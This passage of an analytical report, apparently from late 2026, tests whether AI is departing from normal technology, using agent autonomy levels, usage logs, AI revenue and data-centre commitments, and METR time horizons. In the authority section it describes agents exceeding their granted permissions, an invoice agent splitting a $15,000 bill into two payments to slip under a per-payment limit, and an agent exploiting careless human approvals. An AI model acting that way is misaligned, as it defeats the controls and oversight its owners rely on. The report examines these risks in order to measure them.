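| Access to outside systems | Whether the agent can change suppliers' bank details or only read them | One system may open the way to others |
| Right to start other agents | How many it may start, and with what permissions | Each new agent may get its own spending limit |

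Suppose a company receives 900 invoices a month for less than $1,000, averaging $200, and 100 for more than $1,000, averaging $8,200. An agent that may pay anything under $1,000 without approval decides 90% of the payments but only 18% of the money. Because the limit applies to each payment and not to the total, an agent that can make 500 payments a day could still spend almost $500,000 in a day before anyone noticed, and ten copies with the same limit could spend almost $5 million.

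### Five levels of autonomy

Engineers have long ranked automation by level. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment, and adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues for today's agents. Each level takes its name from the user's role. For the invoice agent, they might work like this:

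| Level | User's role | What happens to an invoice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | A clerk processes it and asks the agent to read the amount or suggest an account code |
| 2 | Collaborator | The clerk and the agent divide the work, and the clerk can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent runs the process but asks the clerk's advice, for example on whom to pay first when cash is short |
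| 4 | Approver | The agent pays it, and contacts the clerk only if it gets stuck or the payment is of a kind that needs approval |
| 5 | Observer | The agent pays it, and the clerk can only read the log or shut the agent down |

The scale describes the user's role but not the stakes. An agent that needs approval above $100 and one that needs it above $1 million can both be level 4. The difference between levels can also be small in practice. Feng and colleagues point out that if a level 4 agent can do something risky after one simple approval, it is about as dangerous as a level 5 agent that needs none.

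One proposed test rates an agent's autonomy by how much help it needs. The agent first works with no help, then with approvals only, then with advice, until it succeeds often enough. The rating would help a company decide how much freedom to allow, but it measures how much autonomy an agent can handle rather than how much authority it has. To measure that authority, researchers must look at the permissions people give agents and at what the agents then do.

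Autonomy scales also differ, so a level number is ambiguous unless the scale is named. The top level is 5 for Feng and colleagues but AL4 in *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026), which starts from AL0. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares published scales, reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Whether that is true depends on how full autonomy is defined, because an invoice agent that people can only monitor through a log and switch off would be at level 5 for Feng and colleagues, however simple its job.

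### What usage logs show

Anthropic can observe how much freedom its customers give their agents. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used data from Claude Code, its programming agent, where the company can follow whole sessions. It also used a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running code or sending a message) by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models.

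The study timed each turn in Claude Code, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. At that pace it would grow roughly tenfold in a year, but it declined somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users doubled.

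The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause, and that users could already give Claude more freedom than they do. As further evidence, it reports that interventions by its staff fell from 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Models also improved during those months, so this does not show that the August models could have handled more freedom.

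A second study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covered about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It used a model to list the meaningful decisions in each session and judge who made them. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as what code to write. Each prompt led Claude to take about 10 actions on average. The average was about 16 in sessions where Claude made most of the planning decisions, and about 8 in sessions where users made most of the execution decisions.

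Experienced users gave Claude more freedom in both studies, though the studies defined experience differently. The first two rows of the table compare people by how many sessions they had completed, and the last two compare them by how well they seemed to understand the task.

| Measure | New users or novices | Practised users or experts |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
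| Turns in which the user interrupts Claude | 5% | About 9% |
| Actions per prompt | 5 | 12 |
| Words of output per prompt | 600 | 3,200 |

People who approve more of Claude's actions automatically also interrupt it more. Anthropic suggests that new users check each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, whereas experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. The second approach would be the kind of supervision that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and many interruptions are not corrections. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or correct Claude, and 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

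The gap between novices and experts in actions per prompt also shrinks when Anthropic adjusts for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family. Each step up its five-point expertise scale then adds 9%. The four steps from novice to expert add about 41% in total, compared with 140% in the unadjusted figures.

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, shows that how much people delegate to Claude depends on the product as well as the user. In the January edition, just over half of conversations on the Claude.ai website were collaborative, with the user learning, revising or getting feedback, while Anthropic found that automated use was dominant in business software built on its models. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) rated Claude's autonomy from 1 to 5 in conversations that produced the same kind of output in different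 products. Claude Code scored higher than the chat and office products for 26 of 31 kinds of output, and by 0.37 points on average across all conversations. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of discussion in chat or the office product but a single prompt in Claude Code.

Claude Code users choose the strongest models more often, but a gap of 0.26 points remained when both groups used Sonnet, a mid-range model. This supports the argument that autonomy is partly a design choice. A company could therefore raise its agents' autonomy abruptly by changing a product, without any advance in AI.

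### Few irreversible actions, many unread results

The sample of tool calls comes closer to measuring the risk of delegating authority to agents. According to Anthropic, 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% seemed to take an irreversible action, such as emailing a customer. The 73% figure is probably too high, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

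These reassuring averages omit the most important figure, the share of irreversible actions that a person reviewed. The sample contains about 8,000 irreversible actions, and the separate percentages are consistent with people having reviewed nearly all of them or hardly any. Human involvement was also lower in complex work, falling from 87% of calls for the simplest tasks to 67% for highly complex ones, perhaps because nobody can approve hundreds of steps one by one.

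Anthropic's own offices may show where delegation to agents is heading. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents worked six hours for every hour worked by the employees directing them. The ratio is less dramatic than it sounds because it assumes a 40-hour week for each employee and adds up the running time of every agent and its helpers (Diario TI, *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*). Agents also spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input (Business Today, *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*).

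Business Today adds that setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, though the data come from one very unusual company. But Wilmers and colleagues also found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Anyone who spends less time than that must leave some of it unread or trust a summary.

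Evidence from outside Anthropic is broadly similar but less detailed. According to Anthropic's summary, a 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues found that agents in real use tend to be simple and supervised by people. Sarkar found that experienced developers are more likely to accept code written by agents. This resembles the pattern in Claude Code, although accepting finished code is different from letting an agent act unchecked. The McKinsey survey covers many companies, but the share that are scaling agents does not show what those agents are allowed to decide.

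### Why these measures can mislead

All the detailed figures come from one company's customers, and programming accounts for nearly half of the tool calls. Software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before they release it. In law or medicine, checking an answer may take as much expertise as producing it, so trust could grow more slowly. Sampling individual actions also gives long programming jobs extra weight, because an agent that makes 500 small edits counts 500 times, while one that refuses a single loan may count only once.

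Running time on its own is a poor measure of an agent's authority because it depends on how fast the model generates text. Anthropic sells a fast mode that generates text 2.5 times as quickly, which would cut a 45-minute turn spent entirely on generating text to 18 minutes without changing what the agent is allowed to do. For the same reason, turn length is not comparable with a time horizon, which measures how long a task takes a skilled person.

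The study of 400,000 sessions also leaves out non-interactive use, in which software can start Claude without a person typing a request. Anthropic says such use makes up a substantial share of activity. Leaving it out could make users seem more involved than they are, because people probably delegate most when they are not present.

Approval can become a formality, too. Feng and colleagues warn that users who lose interest approve actions carelessly, and that an agent with goals of its own could take advantage of this. A log would still record every approval as human control. Companies could check for careless approval by comparing approvals with later audits. If auditors find that 2% of invoices were wrong but the clerk rejected only 0.1%, the clerk caught at most one error in 20. Companies could also plant false invoices and count how many the clerk approves.

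### Authority granted and authority exercised

AI agents in 2026 sometimes exceeded the authority people had given them, so the authority granted to agents needs to be measured separately from the authority they exercise. Permission settings and spending limits show what agents were allowed to do, and activity records show what they did.

An agent can use less authority than its settings grant, or more. An invoice agent with permission to pay up to $10,000 might never pay more than $900 because its suppliers send small bills. Or it might receive a bill for $15,000 and make two payments of $7,500. Each payment is within the limit, but together they defeat its purpose, and a company that checked only the settings would find nothing wrong. The agent may do this without intending to evade the limit. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) notes that less oversight leaves agents more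 room to misread what users want.

Managers who grant agents more authority are choosing to trust them with more. But if agents increasingly act beyond their permissions, people are losing control without choosing to give it up. This would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast even if permissions stayed the same.

### What would signal a break

The clearest sign of a departure from normal technology would be organisations in many sectors routinely letting AI agents make irreversible, high-stakes decisions that nobody reviews. Hospitals might let agents choose operations, banks might let them move clients' savings, and governments might let them cut off benefits. A rise in the 0.8% figure alone would not be enough, because some irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, are usually harmless. Fast automatic control of a narrow process would not be enough either. Narayanan and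 Kapoor point out that people already build specialised tools for the parts of running a nuclear reactor that need superhuman speed, while keeping control of the whole system.

In *Asterisk*, both camps agree that current AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems, including data centres and government decisions. The *AI 2027* camp adds that handing over important decisions might make sense once AI systems have been rigorously shown to be safe enough, which they consider far off. But only Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to hold back in practice, so widespread delegation without review would be much more surprising on their view.

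Companies' responses to costly mistakes by AI agents would be more informative than an increase in delegation alone, which would not prove that AI had become more capable. If financial losses are an effective check on delegation, companies that lose money through an agent's decision should restrict its permissions, and their competitors should become more cautious. The check would have failed if companies across several sectors kept extending their agents' authority after such losses because they could no longer compete without delegating.

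## AI company revenue and infrastructure spending

Revenue is an attractive sign because customers who pay for AI have presumably decided it is worth the money. It can also be observed quickly. Anthropic published its third-quarter revenue on 2 November 2026, three days before BLS published its first productivity estimate for the same quarter. Kokotajlo argued in a comment on Second Thoughts that leading AI companies' revenue is closely related to what AI can do in the real world, and his organisation, the AI Futures Project, uses revenue to help set the dates in its forecasts.

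### Run rates and booked revenue

AI companies usually publicise their run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. When a company is growing fast, its run rate is much higher than its booked revenue, which is what it earned in a given period. Anthropic's run rate was $4 billion in July 2025 and had passed $9 billion by January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports that the company booked $4.59 billion in all of 2025.

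Each company also defines its own run rate. OpenAI's combines revenue from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). On 29 September, Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, cited unnamed sources for a figure close to $70 billion. Ten days later, The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) reported that the run rate was $20 billion lower, which made the September figure about 40% too high. The $70 billion seems to have been what OpenAI expected by the end of the year, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*.

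OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, later said the run rate was close to $50 billion at the end of September. Unnamed sources put it at $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below the company's internal forecast for the quarter.

Anthropic's figures are now more reliable because it had to publish accounts before selling shares to the public. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is dated 26 October. A week later the company added third-quarter results, which are unaudited, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Its shares began trading on 19 November. OpenAI has postponed its own listing until 2027, and its quarterly figures come from an unnamed person cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

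The table gives revenue in billions of dollars. Booked figures marked "about" are calculated from reported totals and growth rates. The two latest Anthropic run rates are press figures from Fortune and The News International's *OpenAI’s revenue run rate nears $70 billion* (2026).

| Quarter | Anthropic, booked | Anthropic, run rate | OpenAI, booked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 1.4 | 4 in July | About 3.4 |
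| Fourth quarter of 2025 | About 2.0 | Over 9 by January | – |
| First quarter of 2026 | About 4.7 | – | – |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 11.6 | 47 in May | About 6.8 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | Over 65 at the end of July | 10 |

Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Even the slower rate, if sustained for a year, would multiply revenue more than fourfold. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown partly to competitors' better models and expects growth to pick up again. OpenAI's sales stalled in October and November, largely because its GPT-6.2 model didn't impress customers, according to the Hindustan Times.

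One company's revenue can rise or fall because customers switch suppliers, so the companies' combined revenue is a better sign of demand for AI. It rose more than fivefold in a year, from about $4.8 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $27 billion.

Even the sum is approximate, because the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently. For example, if a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use an AI model and the cloud company keeps $20, the model's developer might record $100 of revenue and $20 of costs, or just $80 of revenue. In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's revenue came through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата* (2026).

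### What revenue leaves out

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that about 100 million people, or 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users, pay for it. More than a billion use it for free. At the recent pace, advertising brings in $3 billion a year, or less than $3 per free user.

Revenue also omits the benefit customers get beyond what they pay. If a firm pays $20,000 for AI that saves it $100,000, revenue captures a fifth of the benefit. Price cuts can make revenue fall while AI does more work. If prices halve and use grows by 80%, revenue drops by 10%. Price cuts have not yet distorted Anthropic's figures much. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, when it booked $17 billion.

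Some revenue may not reflect useful work, because developers can buy a model's output to train their own systems, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has been trying to limit distillation but has not disclosed how much revenue it brings in, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026).

Still, experiments and distillation are unlikely to explain most of the growth. More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the 12 months to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as before. Lifland argued on Second Thoughts that the revenue trend should count for much more than anecdotes about firms struggling to integrate AI.

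He has a point, but an AI company can have large sales without its customers integrating AI deeply. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that those customers included more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. For a company with sales of $10 billion, $100,000 is 0.001% of revenue. The wide but shallow use that surveys find could produce the same customer list.

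Revenue figures also leave out costs. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to PYMNTS, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic came much closer to breaking even, with an operating loss of $567 million. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the shares it might have to hand over, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss.

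### The share of GDP

Anthropic's last reported run rate of $65 billion and OpenAI's $50 billion add up to $115 billion. If US GDP is about $32 trillion and world GDP about $125 trillion, that equals 0.36% of the first and 0.09% of the second. The time needed to reach 5% at a constant growth rate is:

years = ln(5% / current share) / ln(yearly revenue multiple / yearly GDP multiple)

If revenue triples and GDP grows by 5% in current dollars each year, the calculation for the United States is ln(13.9) / ln(3 / 1.05), or about 2.5 years. The table compares this with two paths in which revenue also triples in the first year but then grows more slowly.

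| Revenue growth | 5% of US GDP | 5% of world GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Triples every year | After 2.5 years | After 3.8 years |
| 200% in the first year, then the rate falls by a third each year | After 3.5 years | Never: the share peaks at 3.1% |
| 200% in the first year, then the rate halves each year | Never: the share peaks at 3.6% | Never: the share peaks at 0.9% |

All three paths look identical after one year. After two years, revenue is nine, seven or six times its starting level, depending on the path, and an observer might still attribute the differences to a disappointing model or a price war. As with adoption curves, the early data do not show when growth will slow.

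The shares also overstate what the two companies themselves contribute to GDP. GDP counts value added, which is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms. Anthropic spent about $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Asianet Newsable. If it bought all of this from other companies, its value added was at most $7 billion, or 41% of its revenue. (National accountants also count some research as investment, so their figure would differ.) The rest is value added by cloud companies, chip makers and electricity suppliers, some of them abroad. Adding Anthropic's revenue to theirs would count the same money more than once.

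The two companies are not the whole industry, however. The $115 billion excludes Google's Gemini and Microsoft's direct sales of OpenAI models, for example.

### Commitments to build and rent data centres

Revenue measures present demand, while companies invest in data centres based on what they expect to sell later. Much of this investment does not appear in the accounts of Anthropic and OpenAI, because they rent computing power from the companies that build the data centres. Anthropic's and OpenAI's rental and purchase commitments show how much computing power they expect to need.

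Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). EconoTimes reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments outside that total. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion by the end of the decade.

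Anthropic's yearly payments are less striking than its total because the commitments extend to 2045. The company owes $69.8 billion within 12 months, about 1.75 times the roughly $40 billion a year it spends on computing and infrastructure at its third-quarter pace. That is a large increase, but much smaller than the twelvefold growth in its quarterly revenue over the previous year. OpenAI would face a steeper increase if it spread $750 billion over four years. It would pay about $190 billion a year, almost four times its current run rate.

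British railway investment peaked at roughly 7% of GDP in 1847, and US telecommunications investment peaked at a little over 1% around 2000. The same shares of US GDP today would be about $2.2 trillion and $400 billion a year. Anthropic's payments for the next 12 months and an average year of OpenAI's commitments total about $260 billion, or 0.8% of US GDP. The comparison is loose. Rental payments also cover electricity and suppliers' profits, and some of the data centres may be abroad, but the total excludes everything that Google, Meta and others build for their own use. AI investment as a whole has therefore probably passed the telecommunications peak, but Anthropic and OpenAI would have to spend more than eight times as much to match the railways.

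Electricity use is a useful check on dollar figures, since companies can sign contracts for data centres that nobody builds. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours, about 0.2% of American electricity consumption. Ten would use about 2%, enough to affect national trends in electricity generation, for which the Stanford tracker found mild evidence of change. This could happen without faster growth in the economy as a whole.

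### Whether the boom is a sign of a break

The argument that a break is under way starts from the size of these commitments. OpenAI cannot pay $190 billion a year out of $50 billion in revenue, so it and its backers must expect revenue to multiply within a few years. AI companies and their backers also have a strong reason to forecast carefully, because they could lose a great deal of money if they are wrong. 24 Chasa reported that when Anthropic had disclosed $518 billion of its commitments, about 80% of that amount was under contracts that it could not cancel or that required payment even if it did not use the capacity.

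Anthropic's growth also resembles what theory predicts when capital replaces labour. Financial Express reports that its yearly revenue grew about thirteenfold while its headcount grew by about 170%. In September 2026 it had roughly 5,300 employees and more than $6.6 million in yearly revenue per employee, up from $1.4 million a year before. But these figures exclude the work of suppliers who design chips and build data centres, which is much of the labour behind that revenue.

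This evidence has a more basic weakness, because the investment would pay off long before AI transformed the economy. Annual revenue of $190 billion would cover OpenAI's average yearly spending commitment, though not its other costs, and would equal only 0.6% of US GDP. OpenAI could therefore become a very large business while AI remained a normal technology.

Investors may also be wrong, since their valuation of Anthropic has swung more in a few weeks than AI's long-run prospects are likely to have changed. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that growing unease over debt-funded AI investment had caused a global selloff in technology shares. Some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week. The shares later sold for $83 in the public offering, opened at $111.50, fell below the offering price, and then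 climbed to 45% above it by early December.

Sceptics add that earlier infrastructure booms ended in heavy losses. Many British railway investors lost money after the 1840s boom, and several American telecommunications companies went bankrupt after 2000. Believers in AI can reply that demand already exceeds supply. Anthropic blames its third-quarter operating loss mainly on computing power bought at short notice, which costs it significantly more than capacity under long contracts. That suggests a shortage today, although shortages also encourage companies to build too much.

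Another reply is that a crash would be poor evidence that AI does not matter, because people kept using the railways and cables after the investors had lost their money. But normal technologies have also gone through a boom, a crash and decades of gradual use, so this reply does not support the claim that AI is departing from their course. AI investors may also have less to fall back on, because chips become obsolete much faster than railway lines.

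A more specific version of the bubble objection concerns companies that fund their own customers. If a chip maker buys $1 billion of shares in an AI company, which spends the money on chips, the chip maker's sales rise by $1 billion although no outside customer has paid for any AI. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside its public offering, according to The Tech Portal, and Amazon and Google each held stakes worth more than $100 billion. Such ties can also spread financial trouble. OpenAI is a major customer of Oracle and Nvidia, so a decline in its business would hurt them too.

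The $26 billion in circular money is small compared with what Anthropic's customers pay, equal to less than five months of its revenue. Mowshowitz points out that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, with positive cash flow in the first half of 2026, so investors' money had paid for little of its growth. OpenAI's operating losses, by contrast, exceed its revenue, so its spending depends on investors staying confident.

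Revenue would be much stronger evidence of a break from the course of a normal technology if it kept tripling after reaching several percent of GDP and most of it came from outside the technology industry. A break in research could still fail to show up in revenue if a company kept its best model to itself, as in *AI 2027*.

A reply to Kokotajlo and Lifland on Second Thoughts called current AI revenue "crazy high for a technology this young" but very low for systems with such impressive benchmark scores. It described the gap as consistent with integration problems and with abilities much more uneven than the scores suggest.

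## Capability tests compared with results in real work

AI models can now solve research-level mathematics problems, but the best-scoring model on a test built from real freelance jobs still fails most of those jobs. How much we can learn about the economy from capability tests depends on how often success on a test leads to finished work that people use.

### How METR builds a time horizon

The most influential measure is the time horizon, which is the length of tasks an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. They wanted a unit that, unlike a score of 70%, has meaning outside the test.

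METR starts with over a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can grade. It pays professionals in those fields to attempt most of them, with roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* describes a task that took experts 23 hours and 37 minutes on average. They had to write functions that process payments and avoid duplicates when transactions arrive from different time zones and in different currencies.

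METR then runs each model six times on every task, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. Models usually do worse on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of human time. The curve can be written like this:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/k). If h is 16 hours and k is 1, the model succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks, 80% of the time on four-hour tasks, and 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person less than ten minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

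A 50% horizon averages over tasks of very different difficulty. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks GPT-5 always succeeded on could rely on it for those, even though its average success rate looks poor.

### From minutes to a working week

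The table shows how the 50% horizon has grown. The values for the first four models come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which was published before METR corrected a modelling mistake. The correction lowered recent results by up to 20%.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
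| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested in March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 200-fold in 35 months, which means that it doubled every four and a half months on average. Published estimates of the doubling time vary with the starting date and the success rate:

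| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, from 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| METR, from 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| METR, from 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| UK AI Security Institute, 80% horizon | 4.2 months | 7-fold |
| METR's November 2026 update, as reported in the press | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Within a year, a 16-hour horizon would grow to about 275 hours at the fastest estimated rate and to 58 hours at the slowest. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a forecast from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) took up a sizable part of spending on computing power. The November figure shows no slowdown yet.

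Readings above 16 hours are unreliable because METR's older test contained too few tasks that the best models could not do. Suppose a test included ten eight-hour tasks, and k is again 1. A model that solves six of them has a horizon of 12 hours. Seven successes give 19 hours, eight give 32 and nine give 72. If the model solves all ten, the results set no upper limit. METR fits its curve to every task at once, but the same problem explains why its confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports this interval and concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 might be a statistical artefact.

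The choice of tasks and statistical model also affects the estimates. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2.3 hours on its original test and 3.6 hours on the enlarged one, though it says the new estimates generally fell within the original margins of error. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR warned that results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models became able to complete nearly all the tasks.

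*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new test that METR published on 20 November 2026, which adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That fits the earlier trend. A horizon of 16 hours in March that doubled every four months would reach about 45 hours by September, when Astra appeared. The comparison is rough because the tests differ and 16 hours was only a lower bound for Mythos Preview.

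### How quickly hard tests ran out

Models have saturated ordinary benchmarks even faster, as both camps expected. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 launched in July 2025 with 50 research-level mathematics problems, of which the best model solved about 5%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, missing only one problem. It later solved that one, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, but the corrections can hardly explain most of the rise.

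AI models took less time to approach a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player must discover. People can solve all of them. The best model scored 0.5% at the launch in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. On 3 September, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the test, reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's context. The foundation treats the lower score as the like-for-like figure. Comparing 30.2% with 99.9% would overstate how much the models improved in those six weeks, because part of the difference comes from the harness.

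A test cannot measure further progress once models have solved nearly all of it, so Epoch AI combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index. The index estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. Easy tests distinguish between weak models and hard tests between strong ones, and results from models that have taken both kinds make it possible to place all the models and tests on one scale. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026.

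Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. Its later estimate, for the period since September 2024, is 14 points a year. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's own version of the index. This might be the start of a second acceleration, but the evidence is weak because the difference is only about two points and the estimates cover different periods and use different versions of the index. Epoch AI's data show one increase in pace around 2024, followed by fairly steady progress.

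*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a more basic objection. It argues that test scores can rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another, and so cannot show whether progress is accelerating. Suppose three models released a year apart score 100, 110 and 120. A scale that gave them 100, 110 and 140 would rank them the same way but make progress seem to speed up, and the ranking alone cannot establish which scale is right.

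Time horizons partly avoid this objection because they are measured in hours, which have meaning outside the test. They also agree with the index. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, a gain of 14 points a year implies a doubling every 4.3 months, and a gain of 16.4 points implies one every 3.7 months. The agreement supports the arithmetic, but both measures rely mainly on problems with checkable answers and could overstate progress in the same way.

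### Clean tasks and messy work

The main objection to capability tests is that they may lack construct validity, meaning that they may not measure the ability they are taken to measure. Lee points out that most benchmark tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. At work, people often have to figure out what needs doing, their goals change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

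Witkin's *Against the METR graph* supports its criticism with METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work. METR's original tasks involved no other agents to coordinate or compete with, few required careful use of a limited resource, and very few had a penalty for mistakes. An engineer who deletes a customer's database can't just start again, whereas a model that makes a mistake in a test usually loses only time. METR also found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when graders judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

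The November update tried to include such work. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. Weak judgment would be easy to explain, because developers can most readily use reinforcement learning on tasks where a computer can tell success from failure.

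Other critics question the human completion times. Marcus objects to using them to measure difficulty, since a long task may contain many easy steps. METR excludes tasks that people could split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour problems do not count as a 1,000-hour task. Witkin argues that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its own peers. METR replies in part that its contractors average about five years of relevant experience, but it accepts that they know much less about each task than someone who works on the project every day. It therefore compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer.

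This error matters less if it is proportionally the same at every task length. If employees who know the project would finish every task in half the time, all the horizons halve and the doubling time stays the same. But familiarity probably helps more on long tasks. If insiders needed as long as METR's contractors for a 3.5-minute task but only a tenth of the time for a 12-hour one, the rise in time horizon from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 would shrink from about 200-fold to 20-fold, and the doubling time would grow from four and a half months to eight. METR also relies on expert estimates where it lacks reliable human times, and long tasks are the most expensive to time.

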